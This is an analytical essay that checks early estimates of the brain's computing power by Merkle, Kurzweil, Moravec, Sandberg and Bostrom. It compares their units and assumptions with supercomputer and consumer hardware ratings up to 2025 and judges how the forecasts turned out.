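Merkle deliberately chose an event that uses little energy. He assumed small nodes and left out other energy used by an impulse. Thicker fibres and fibres without myelin also use more energy per millimetre. His estimate of how many jumps the brain has energy for is therefore too high, though he thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

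A rough estimate of the cell's fuel use suggests that the error could be about that large. Discharging Merkle's capacitor by 0.11 volts takes about 600,000 sodium ions. Pumps use one molecule of ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, to push three of them back out, so each jump uses about 200,000 molecules. At Sandberg's figure of 10^-19 joules per molecule, that is 2 × 10^-14 joules, four times Merkle's figure. *Cable energy function of cortical axons* (Ju, Hines and Yu, 2016) reports that counting sodium ions still underestimates the energy used, by 20 to 70%. With both corrections, 10 watts would power only 1.5 to 4 × 10^14 jumps per second.

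The 10 watts are also a guess. Comparing a busy brain with a resting one doesn't show how much energy goes into useful computation, because the two use nearly the same amount. Sharna Jamadar's lab put the difference at 5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

Researchers have instead estimated how much energy each process in the brain uses. *Synapses* describes an early energy budget for the rat's cortex in which nerve impulses used 47% of the total. That share of 25 watts is close to 12 watts, slightly more than Merkle allowed. Researchers later revised the budget because it relied on the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is less efficient than the myelinated fibres of vertebrates. Sandberg attributes only about 13% of the energy to impulses, or a little over 3 watts, which would cut Merkle's total to about a third.

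The bound applies only to signals sent the way the brain sends them. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, and Sandberg finds that at that limit 20 watts could power roughly 10^22 operations per second. The result of dividing power by energy depends almost entirely on which event the author counts.

### One synapse per millimetre

To compare the energy figure with his count of synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. Neuroscience textbooks didn't usually give this, so he estimated it from vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a bit further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one Ranvier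 op is equivalent to about one synapse operation.

The signal could cross at most a hundred synapses in the available time, and only if it took no time to travel between them. If it crosses only ten, it travels ten millimetres for each synapse operation, and the total falls to 2 × 10^14 synapse operations per second.

A more serious problem is that Merkle's conversion ignores the branching of nerve fibres. He counted the synapses along one route through the brain, but at every stage the impulse also travels down the neuron's other branches to thousands of synapses off that route. His count of 10^16 synapse operations includes those synapses, so the conversion should too.

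One synapse per millimetre of fibre is impossible for a brain with 10^15 synapses, because it would need 10^15 millimetres of fibre, or a billion kilometres. Even if the fibre were only 0.3 micrometres thick, it would fill about 70 litres, while a brain has a volume of about 1.5 litres. To fit, the fibres must carry at least about 50 synapses per millimetre, or about 5 if the brain has 10^14 synapses.

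By Merkle's method, 50 synapses per millimetre would raise the total to 10^17 synapse operations per second. But he charged only for the impulse's journey, and synapses use energy too. Sandberg recounts a seminar calculation by Karlheinz Meier that puts each synaptic transmission at 10^-14 joules, twice what Merkle allowed for a millimetre of travel. Adding this cost changes the result considerably:

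| Synapses per millimetre | Synapse operations per second, travel only | Synapse operations per second, travel and synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^16 | 9.5 × 10^14 |
| 50 | 10^17 | 10^15 |

If we count only the energy signals use to travel along nerve fibres, the estimated number of operations per second is proportional to the assumed density of synapses. If we also count the energy used at each synapse, 10 watts can't power more than 10^15 operations per second, however closely the synapses are packed. By Merkle's formula, thin fibres without myelin use about ten times as much energy per millimetre, but this only halves the number of operations at 5 synapses per millimetre and hardly matters at 50. Merkle's 2 × 10^15 is therefore a reasonable rough upper limit for synapse operations per second, even though his argument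 for one synapse per millimetre doesn't work.

### Between 10^13 and 10^16 "operations"

Merkle concluded that the brain's raw computational power is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The copy he posted to the newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989 has quotation marks around "raw" and "operations", which suggests that he was using the words loosely, but the web copy doesn't. Sandberg and Bostrom later listed the whole range next to his energy estimate, although the range also covers his other two estimates.

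The top of the range, 10^16, comes from counting synapses and is five times the maximum that Merkle had just calculated from energy. He called the energy figure "only slightly smaller". But if that figure is an upper bound, as he said, then 10^16 is too high. The energy figure allows his 10^15 synapses an average of 2 impulses per second each, not 10.

Merkle's range starts at 10^13, although the retina estimate started at 10^12. He did not explain the difference, but he wrote that the energy figure was two orders of magnitude above the retina estimate. That is true of the middle of the estimate, 10^13, so he probably used the middle as his lower limit. The current neuron count also gives 10^13, but his uncertainty in 1989 extended down to 10^12.

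A bigger difficulty is that the range combines three units. Merkle thought that analog adds "seem intuitively more powerful" than synapse operations or Ranvier ops, so he was not surprised that the brain performs fewer of them. If one analog add did the work of 200 synapse operations, 10^13 analog adds would equal 2 × 10^15 synapse operations, and the retina and energy estimates would agree exactly. The gap between them would then come from the choice of units rather than from uncertainty about the brain. By putting both in one range, Merkle treated them as competing values for the same quantity.

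An analog add is probably not so much more powerful than a synapse operation, since the change that an impulse makes to the receiving cell's voltage is itself a kind of addition. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses, each operating 12 times a second. That comes to about 10^10 synapse operations per second, the same as Merkle's number of analog adds. Carlsmith could not trace the source of the figure of a billion synapses.

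If the two units are about the same size, most of the gap comes from the scaling factor. Merkle multiplied by the ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons, but brain neurons have far more synapses. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina. Multiplying 10^10 by that ratio gives 10^15 to 10^16, a range that includes both the energy estimate and the synapse count.

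### What Merkle wanted the number for

Thomas Donaldson, who read the article on a cryonics mailing list, suspected the estimate was off by as much as a factor of ten but considered that trivial. He wanted to know what the number meant at all. He argued that a computer's speed depends on how well its design suits the problem, so a benchmark result on one problem is a poor guide to its speed on another.

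Merkle (1989), in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, agreed about benchmarks but thought the point largely irrelevant. He argued that the brain shows how well a device of its capacity can perform the tasks it already does, so a machine with a million times the capacity, designed for one of those tasks, could do it a million times faster or handle a million cases at once. His main point was that such hardware was coming, and that people should think beforehand about who would control it and for what purpose.

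Besides comparing the brain with a supercomputer then under construction, Merkle's original article predicted desktop computers capable of 10^25 gate operations per second, each with the abilities of "a billion to a trillion human beings". Those numbers are 10^25 divided by 10^16 and by 10^13, so Merkle was treating one gate operation as equal to a synapse operation or an analog add. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 160 gates. If each of the brain's operations is worth one such addition, the desktop computer would match six million to six billion people.

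## Why do Kurzweil's estimates run from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second?

In the 1990s, Kurzweil estimated the brain's calculations per second (cps) by counting one calculation for each update of a connection between two neurons. By 2005, he was counting a thousand calculations per update in one estimate, while in others he counted the steps of programs that do the work of part of the brain.

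| Estimate | Multiplication | Result, cps | One calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 and 1999 | 10^14 connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 | One update of one connection |
| 2005, retina | 10^9 × 75,000 | about 10^14 | One computer instruction |
| 2005, hearing | 10^11 × 1,000 | 10^14 | One step of a program that locates sounds |
| 2005, cerebellum | 10^4 per neuron × 10^11 neurons | 10^15 | One step of a simulation of neurons |
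| 2005, planning figure | The results above, rounded up | 10^16 | Not specified |
| 2005, copying a person | 10^16 synaptic events × 1,000 | 10^19 | One step in simulating a synaptic event |
| 2012 | 3 × 10^8 recognizers × 3,000 × 100 per second | 9 × 10^13 | One step of a pattern-recognition program |

### One calculation per connection

The estimate in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, dates from 1992 or earlier. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil (1992) wrote that the brain has 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections all working at once. At about 200 computations per second per connection, the total is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He used the same figure, "20 million billion", in a talk that appears in Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*.

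The column compares the brain with Ricoh's RN100, a computer built to run neural networks, which could process 128 million "connection computations" per second. Kurzweil concluded that the RN100 was 150 million times slower than the brain. The comparison is fair in one respect, because it counts connection updates for both the computer and the brain.

The choice of unit alone could change the figure by a factor of 80, because an ordinary computer needed many instructions for each update. Kurzweil wrote that specialised machines like Ricoh's were about a thousand times faster than neural networks simulated on PCs, which implies roughly 128,000 updates per second for a PC. If that PC ran at 10 MIPS, it used about 80 instructions for each update. Matching 2 × 10^16 updates per second would then take about 1.6 × 10^18 instructions per second.

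### Two hundred times per second

The weakest number in this estimate is the rate of 200 per second. Kurzweil doesn't explain it in the column, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he got the same rate from a neuron's "reset time" of five milliseconds. A neuron that needs five milliseconds to recover after each impulse can fire at most 200 times per second. Using that rate for the whole brain assumes that every neuron always fires at its maximum rate.

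At the average rates Carlsmith uses, 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, 10^14 connections carry 10^13 to 10^14 impulses per second, 200 to 2,000 times fewer than Kurzweil's figure. Even Sandberg's upper limit of 3.1 impulses per second gives only 3 × 10^14. When Merkle's energy calculation includes the energy synapses use, it gives a limit of about 10^15 synapse operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure.

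But Kurzweil's number of connections may be too low. It is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and Kurzweil wrote of a quadrillion connections (10^15), ten times as many, in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). With that number, the average rates give 10^14 to 10^15 impulses per second, still 20 to 200 times fewer than his 1990s estimate.

The rate of 200 per second is easier to defend if the estimate describes a computer program. A simple neural-network program updates every connection at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. If each step represents five milliseconds, the program updates each connection 200 times per second. But Kurzweil presented the number as what the brain does, and a better program could skip connections with no incoming signal. If each neuron fired once per second, that program could skip 199 of every 200 updates.

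Counting impulses could also miss some of the brain's computation. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, argued that neurons learn even when they don't fire, because their proteins and local voltages also process information. If so, a low firing rate doesn't mean the brain computes little. But his argument doesn't support 200 updates per second either, since that number comes from how fast neurons can fire.

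### Scaling up working programs

In 2005, Kurzweil switched to the functional method for his main estimates. He started from programs that do the work of three parts of the nervous system and scaled each one up to the whole brain.

The first was Moravec's program for the retina, which he scaled by weight to get about 10^14 instructions per second.

The second estimate came from Lloyd Watts, whose group had built working models of the parts of the brain that process sound. People locate sounds partly by the tiny difference between their arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that a program needs 10^11 cps to do this as well as a person. Kurzweil wrote that the regions responsible contain "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons, and multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^14. Because 0.1 percent is a minimum, this calculation gives a maximum. If the regions contain 1% of the neurons, the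 result is 10^13. The estimate could also be too low, because those regions may do more than locate sounds, and the program would then reproduce only part of their work.

For the third estimate, he used a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10^8 cps, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps. This is the longest extrapolation of the three, since it multiplies the simulation's computation by ten million. The cerebellum is also unusually regular. Kurzweil noted that it repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

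Kurzweil argued that the similar results "corroborate" the approach. They are similar partly because he didn't scale them all in the same way. He scaled the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. The cost per neuron in each program shows how much difference this makes:

| Part modelled | Calculations per second per neuron | Whole brain, scaled by neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10 | 10^12 |
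| Sound location | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 10,000 | 10^15 |

The three estimates differ by a factor of a thousand when scaled by neurons, and scaling them all by size might not make them agree either. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a personal blog's review of Kurzweil's latest book, the cerebellum has three quarters of the brain's neurons and a tenth of its volume. At 10,000 cps per neuron, the cerebellum would need 7.5 × 10^14 cps, and a brain ten times as large would need 7.5 × 10^15, about a hundred times the retina figure. The three programs therefore support a single number much less strongly than Kurzweil suggested.

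### A safety margin and an upper bound

Kurzweil described his estimates as running from 10^14 to 10^15 cps. He then chose 10^16, the figure that readers of the 2005 book are most likely to remember, although none of these calculations produced it. He called it "more conservative" because researchers were at an early stage of working out how the brain functions. By conservative he meant high, since a higher requirement delays when computers will meet it.

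The margin was less clear in Kurzweil's interviews. "I figure we need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second," he told Forbes, as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). He told Computerworld that the same number was "sufficient", which does not mean that all of it is needed. By his own estimates, between 1% and 10% of that amount could be enough.

The highest estimate, 10^19, is for uploading a particular person, with that person's memories and personality. Kurzweil thought this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts, whereas 10^14 to 10^16 cps would probably be enough to reproduce human abilities in general. To estimate the computation needed for uploading, he reused the multiplication from the 1990s. With 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, he got "about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second". The exact product is 2 × 10^16,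 the same as before.

This time, however, he allowed about 1,000 calculations for each transaction, to account for the complicated ways in which signals interact in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. In 1999 he had counted each transaction as one calculation and assumed the same rate of transactions. The new estimate was therefore a thousand times higher, although both were given in "calculations per second".

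The rate of 200 per second is too high here as well. With 0.1 to 1 impulse per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per impulse, the total would fall to between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations per second, assuming the simulation calculates nothing between impulses. A detailed model may have to keep calculating the voltage in every branch, which would make the reduction smaller. Kurzweil called 10^19 an upper bound, but it is one only if 1,000 calculations per impulse are enough, and they may not be if Dettmers is right about proteins.

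His estimates of the brain's memory in the same book have a similar range. For functional memory, he assumed 10 million "chunks" of knowledge at a million bits each, or 10^13 bits. To store the state of every connection, he allowed 10,000 bits for each of 10^14 connections, or 10^18 bits. For both memory and speed, the estimate for a detailed copy is 100,000 times the lowest functional estimate.

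### Three hundred million pattern recognizers

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil based a new estimate on a theory of how the neocortex works. The neocortex is the folded outer part of the brain, which he considered responsible for most of what people call thinking. He proposed that it consists of small modules, each of which learns to recognise one pattern, such as the crossbar of a letter A. Some modules take the outputs of others as inputs, so a module can recognise a letter from its strokes or a word from its letters.

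He calculated the number of modules as follows:

- 500,000 cortical columns × 60,000 neurons = 30 billion neurons
- 30 billion neurons ÷ 100 per module = 300 million modules

He gave the same numbers in Fortune's *can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013). The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 100 neurons per module is "a rough estimate", and the modules have no physical boundaries that would let an anatomist count them. If each module contained 1,000 neurons, there would be 30 million modules.

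Kurzweil checked the total against the number of patterns a person knows. An expert masters about 100,000 chunks of knowledge, and he supposed that the brain stores each one about 100 times, which makes 10 million. He then added wider professional knowledge and common sense to reach "well over 100 million". The check is loose because he also wrote that the number of copies varies from fewer than ten to thousands.

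Kurzweil based his estimate for a single module on his experience with hierarchical hidden Markov models, programs that recognise speech by calculating which sequence of sounds and words is most likely. He estimated that emulating one module for one cycle takes 3,000 calculations, and said that most simulations use only a fraction of that. At 100 cycles per second, each module needs 300,000 calculations per second, so 300 million modules need 9 × 10^13, or about 10^14.

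This comes to 3,000 cps per neuron, compared with 200,000 in the 1999 estimate. Most of the difference comes from treating a hundred neurons as a single unit. A hundred neurons with 1,000 connections each have 100,000 connections, but in his memory estimate Kurzweil gave a module an average of only eight inputs and eight links back down. If his theory of what the module does is right, the program doesn't have to simulate the other connections.

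Sandberg's 1998 estimate of 10^16 shows how much the total depends on this. He also used groups of about a hundred neurons and a rate of 100 cycles per second, but he assumed a million links per group, which required a million instructions per cycle instead of 3,000. Each group therefore needed about 300 times as much computation, but his total was only about a hundred times higher because Kurzweil had three times as many groups.

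Kurzweil's estimate of 10^14 cps for simulating the brain covers only the neocortex. It leaves out the cerebellum, which he had told Forbes contains more than half of the brain's neurons. At his 2005 estimate of 10,000 cps per neuron, the cerebellum alone would need more than 5 × 10^14 cps, over five times as much as the neocortex.

Kurzweil later described the 2005 result in a way that made the two books agree more closely. In a self-interview on the website for the 2012 book, under the heading *About The Author*, he wrote that he had "derived" about 10^14 in 2005 and had used a range up to 10^16 only to be conservative. He did not mention the cerebellum estimate of 10^15.

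### The figure in *The Singularity Is Nearer*

According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) estimates the brain's computing power at 10^14 calculations per second. Kurzweil previously used 10^16, and the new figure is the bottom of his old range. If it proves too low, he expects computers to become powerful enough soon afterwards to simulate the activity of proteins in every neuron. The reviewer, who spent much of his career making programs run faster, objected that a calculation is "a pretty slippery item", since some instructions take several times as long as others.

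Kurzweil names the unit slightly differently when he discusses machines in *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he plots the "computations per second" that a dollar buys. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates covering 2022 to 2025, he describes the same trend in "calculations". He seems to use the two words interchangeably.

*A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022) also gives 10^14, but it is weak evidence of what Kurzweil thought in 2022 because it is the 2012 self-interview with a new date. It still names IBM's Sequoia as the fastest supercomputer "today". *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT News, 2025) reports a 2025 lecture in which he predicted that merging with AI will expand human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. That prediction doesn't depend on how many calculations a brain performs.

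### Does a factor of 100,000 matter?

Kurzweil defended such rough numbers mainly by arguing that computers improve exponentially. He wrote in 2005 that if his estimate was a thousand times too low, the Singularity (his term for a vast expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines) would come only about eight years later. An error by a factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one.

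The reasoning is sound, but the delays depend on how fast computers improve. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so a delay of eight years assumes that each doubling takes less than ten months. For larger errors, Kurzweil assumed even faster doubling. Progress since then has been slower. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which works out to one doubling every sixteen months over roughly eighteen years.

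| Error in the brain estimate | Delay, Kurzweil in 2005 | Delay at one doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 15 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 21 years | 40 years |

At the slower rate, computing power would take about 22 years to grow from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second. That difference matters little for predicting whether machines will match the brain this century, but a great deal for predicting the year.

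Kurzweil's lower estimate for the brain partly offsets slower progress in computing than he projected. His 2005 chart showed personal computers going from about 10^9 cps to 10^16 by 2025, which at a steady pace is a two-millionfold improvement in eighteen years. The actual improvement was 11,200-fold, more than a hundred times smaller, while his brain estimate fell by a factor of 100, to 10^14. Nothing suggests that he lowered it for this reason, since 10^14 was already among his estimates in 2005.

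Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, has stayed the same. It never depended closely on the brain figure, as the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* shows. Kurzweil put all living human brains together at 10^26 cps and expected the world to be producing that much new computing power every year by the early 2030s. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when yearly production would be a billion times greater, and a hundredfold change in the estimate for one brain is small compared with that factor. AI Impacts found it unclear why the turning point should come then rather than in the 2030s.

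Another problem with the argument from exponential growth is that it treats the whole range as uncertainty about a single quantity. Kurzweil's figures are for three different quantities, so all of them could be correct at once. The 1999 figure is for how many times per second the brain's connections could operate. The figures of 10^14 and 10^15 are for programs that match what the brain can do, and 10^19 is for a copy of one person's brain.

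Faster computers would close the gap in speed between these projects, but speed alone isn't enough for either. Someone would have to work out what each part of the brain computes before writing a program that runs at 10^14 cps. Copying a person requires less of that knowledge, but it needs a scan of that person's brain detailed enough to show the individual connections. Kurzweil recognised that hardware was not sufficient, and in 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer. That forecast depends on progress in neuroscience, so it can't be derived from the doubling time of computers.

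## Which computer ratings were the brain figures compared with?

Merkle gave his brain figure in synapse operations, Moravec in instructions and Kurzweil in "calculations". They compared these figures with supercomputers rated in FLOP/s, so only the computer figures referred to floating-point arithmetic. Most writers then dropped the words "floating-point", which made the brain and computer figures seem to share a unit.

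### Four supercomputers

| Writer | Computer | Writer's figure, per second | Measured FLOP/s | Peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | TF-1 | 10^12 floating-point operations | none | 10^12 (planned) |
| Bostrom, 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.5 × 10^12 "ops" | 1.34 × 10^12 | 1.83 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 2004 | Virginia Tech cluster | over 10^13 "ops" | 1.03 × 10^13 | 1.76 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 10^14 "calculations" | 1.37 × 10^14 | 1.84 × 10^14 |

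Only Merkle gave the unit's full name. He expected hardware to overtake the brain soon, and gave as an example the TF-1, a computer that IBM was building to perform 10^12 floating-point operations per second by 1991. That number equals the low end of his retina estimate, but the estimate was in analog adds, and he gave no conversion between the two units. The TF-1 did not reach that speed on schedule. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, Intel's ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, was the first computer to reach it.

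Intel left "floating-point" out of the headline of its December 1996 announcement, "One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!", which Carder-Russell (1997) reposted to a mailing list in *Intel and the teraflop*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar wording in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), where he rated the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, ASCI Red, at 1.5 × 10^12 "ops". This figure lies between the measured and peak speeds that TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives for November, but it is closer to the peak of 1.45 trillion listed in June, before the machine grew from 7,264 processors to 9,152. Bostrom may have used the June figure, because an early version of his paper (Bostrom 1997) refers to a machine "we have today (or will have in December 1997)".

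Bostrom used "ops" for three different things. They were FLOP for ASCI Red and instructions for his lower brain figure, 10^14, which came from Moravec. For his upper figure, they were bits of signal. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17 ops without explaining why one bit should require one operation.

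Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a cluster, and Moravec described the result as "over 10 trillion ops". TOP500 lists the cluster's Linpack speed in November 2003 as 10.28 trillion FLOP/s, but Moravec's brain figure was in instructions per second. The cluster's 2,200 processors ran at 2 GHz, for a total of 4.4 trillion clock ticks per second, so they would have had to average more than two instructions per tick to execute 10 trillion instructions per second. The chip could do that, but few programs would have sustained that rate.

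Kurzweil told Forbes in August 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L was "already at 100 trillion" calculations per second, according to The Kurzweil Library. TOP500 had measured it at 136.8 trillion FLOP/s in June. Kurzweil's wording was common at the time, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) explains teraflops as "trillions of calculations per second". But his figures for smaller computers were partly based on Moravec's computer data, which are in MIPS. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* lists these data among the sources for Kurzweil's chart of computing power. "Calculation" could therefore mean a FLOP for a supercomputer and an instruction for a desktop.

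IBM doubled Blue Gene/L again that autumn, and TOP500 (2005) listed it at 280.6 trillion FLOP/s. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which implies a brain figure of 10^14. Kurzweil's brain figure was a hundred times higher, at 10^16, so by his estimate the same computer had less than 3% of a brain's power.

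In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom also concluded that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate. He then discussed Blue Brain, a project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons on a computer running at 22.8 × 10^12 "flops". He scaled up this machine's FLOP/s rating to get a figure of about 2 × 10^19 "ops" for the whole brain. To do so he multiplied by about a million, which covers 10 billion neurons, but elsewhere in his paper he gave the brain 100 billion. With that number, the result would be 2 × 10^20.

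### How Moravec rated ordinary computers

Moravec did not count the instructions that each computer executed. In the commentary that Hanson and others wrote on his 1998 paper, he explained that he took his numbers for recent machines from benchmark suites and converted them:

- 1 point on SPEC92 = 1 MIPS
- 1 point on SPEC95 = 40 MIPS
- 1 point on MacBench = 0.66 MIPS

SPEC scores compare a computer's speed with that of a reference machine. The reference machine for SPEC92 was the VAX-11/780, so a computer that Moravec rated at 100 MIPS ran the test programs about a hundred times faster than a VAX. A SPEC95 point represented much more speed because SPEC95 used a newer and faster reference machine.

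Moravec compared 100 million MIPS for the brain with the MIPS rating of a desktop computer. His brain figure was a count of instructions, based on 100 program steps for each edge or motion detection. The desktop rating, like all VAX-based MIPS, was a speed relative to a VAX, so the two figures measured different things.

Sandberg objected that MIPS depends heavily on the benchmark and on the processor's architecture. He thought it probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it was useful for comparing two very different systems. He accepted it because he had no better measure and because the resulting errors would matter little in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

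Moravec replied that MIPS was only a convenient common notation. The benchmark suites tested memory and cache as well as arithmetic, and they usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is a good answer for desktop computers, and a factor of two is small compared with the hundredfold range in his scaling factor. But it doesn't address Sandberg's doubt about very different systems, because SPEC92 can't be run on a brain. Moravec's link between brains and MIPS depended on the retina program, so better benchmarks could not strengthen it.

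### Two workstations' worth of a supercomputer

Moravec knew from experience that a parallel computer can deliver much less computing power than its size suggests. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine CM-2, a grid of thousands of tiny processors. He tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing numbers to each other that he never got more than about 40 effective MIPS, or less than 10,000 instructions per second from each processor. At best, this was about twice the speed of the 20 MIPS workstation on his desk.

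The CM-2 was very good at problems that suited its grid, but Moravec's problem did not fit it. The Linpack benchmark suits most supercomputers much better. ASCI Red achieved 73% of its peak speed on Linpack, the Virginia Tech cluster 58% and Blue Gene/L about 75%. Still, a machine's advertised rating could be well above its Linpack result. Bostrom noted in 1998 that the US Department of Energy had ordered a "10 Tops" computer from IBM for the year 2000. This became ASCI White, which reached 4.9 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack in November 2000 and 7.2 trillion the following June.

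Moravec rated the largest supercomputers of 1998, made up of thousands or tens of thousands of fast microprocessors, at "a few million MIPS". If that means 3 million MIPS for ASCI Red, each of its 9,152 processors is rated at about 330 MIPS. This is a reasonable speed for one such chip running alone, so he probably added up the chips' individual speeds and ignored the time they spend waiting for each other. Elsewhere in the same paper he wrote that the latest supercomputers did "a trillion calculations per second", which is close to ASCI Red's Linpack result and a few times lower than his MIPS figure.

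The right rating for a brain-like program depends on how much its processors would have to communicate. Bostrom expected brain simulations to be relatively easy to split among many processors. The arithmetic is easy to split because it can be divided by neuron, but every impulse has to reach thousands of other neurons, some of them on distant processors. Merkle had identified this problem in 1989. A simulation of individual neurons could therefore run further below peak speed than Linpack does.

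### When supercomputers reached 10^14 and 10^16

Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s between November 2004, when it ran at 7.07 × 10^13, and June 2005. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in November 2011, at 1.05 × 10^16. These speeds were measured with the Linpack benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers. A computer can do 32-bit arithmetic at least as fast, so computers reached these speeds in 32-bit arithmetic no later than these dates.

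TOP500 doesn't measure instructions per second, so those dates need an estimate. One instruction per clock tick is a fair guess for a large machine, because its processors can complete more than one per tick but often have to wait for data. At that rate, the 131,072 processors Blue Gene/L had in November 2005, running at 700 MHz, would execute 9.2 × 10^13 instructions per second, or 92 million MIPS, close to Moravec's 100 million. Its peak of 367 trillion FLOP/s is four times higher because one of its instructions could multiply and add two pairs of numbers at once.

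The choice of unit hardly affects the date when computers reached 10^14, but it matters more for 10^16. Assuming one instruction per core per clock tick, the K computer executed only about 1.4 × 10^15 instructions per second. On the same assumption, China's Sunway TaihuLight, with 10.6 million cores at 1.45 GHz, was probably the first to pass 10^16, in 2016.

### What $1,000 buys

At about $1,000, the two units give completely different answers. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at $999, has 10,752 arithmetic units. Each can do a multiplication and an addition per tick at 2.62 GHz:

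- 10,752 × 2 × 2.62 billion = 56 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s

That peak speed is a little over half of 10^14 and about 1/180 of 10^16. The larger RTX 5090 has a peak speed of 105 trillion FLOP/s and a list price of $1,999. Since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, a buyer in 2025 could get 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly the price Moravec had in mind, not counting the rest of the computer.

General-purpose processors fall far short of Moravec's figure for the brain. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop chip that sold for about $600 in 2025, has 16 cores running at around 5 GHz. Each core can complete at most eight instructions per clock cycle, and two is more typical of difficult programs. The chip therefore executes between 1.6 × 10^11 and 6.4 × 10^11 instructions per second, or 160,000 to 640,000 MIPS, which is 150 to 600 times less than Moravec's figure. A 2026 chip twice as fast would still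 be at least 75 times too slow. Moravec's MIPS are based on benchmarks and could differ from this count by a factor of a few, but not by enough to close the gap.

The graphics card is so much faster because each of its instructions applies to 32 numbers at once. It starts fewer than 10^12 instructions per second, not many more than the desktop chip. It works well on tasks that repeat the same step across a large array, such as finding edges in an image, and poorly on programs with many branches. Moravec defined his ratings by the smallest universal computer that could imitate a given brain or machine. Moravec (1998) warned in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* that a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. A graphics card is somewhere between these two kinds of machine.

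FLOP/s ratings also depend on how many bits are used for each number. Nvidia advertises the same $999 card at 1,801 trillion "AI" operations per second. This peak rating counts 4-bit arithmetic and assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. By that count, $1,000 buys eighteen times Moravec's figure but less than a fifth of Kurzweil's 10^16.

### How the forecasts turned out

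Moravec's forecasts for supercomputers were good. In the late 1970s he thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a computer matching his first brain figure, 10^12 operations per second, in about 20 years. Sandia, one of those laboratories, had ASCI Red running at that speed by December 1996. In 1998 he wrote that the successors of the largest supercomputers would be "more than powerful enough" in a decade, and Blue Gene/L met that forecast in seven years.

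His forecasts for personal computers depend on the unit:

| Forecast | FLOP/s | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | 2003 | about 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | 2017 | 16 to 60 times short in 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in home computers before 2030 | 2025, for about $2,000 | 150 to 600 times short in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2020 | 180 times short in 2025 | over 15,000 times short in 2025 |

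The first entry is the Virginia Tech cluster, which cost $5.2 million according to R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003). Two such clusters would have come close to 10^13 instructions per second if they executed one instruction per clock tick. The 2017 entry is Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card with a peak of 11 trillion FLOP/s.

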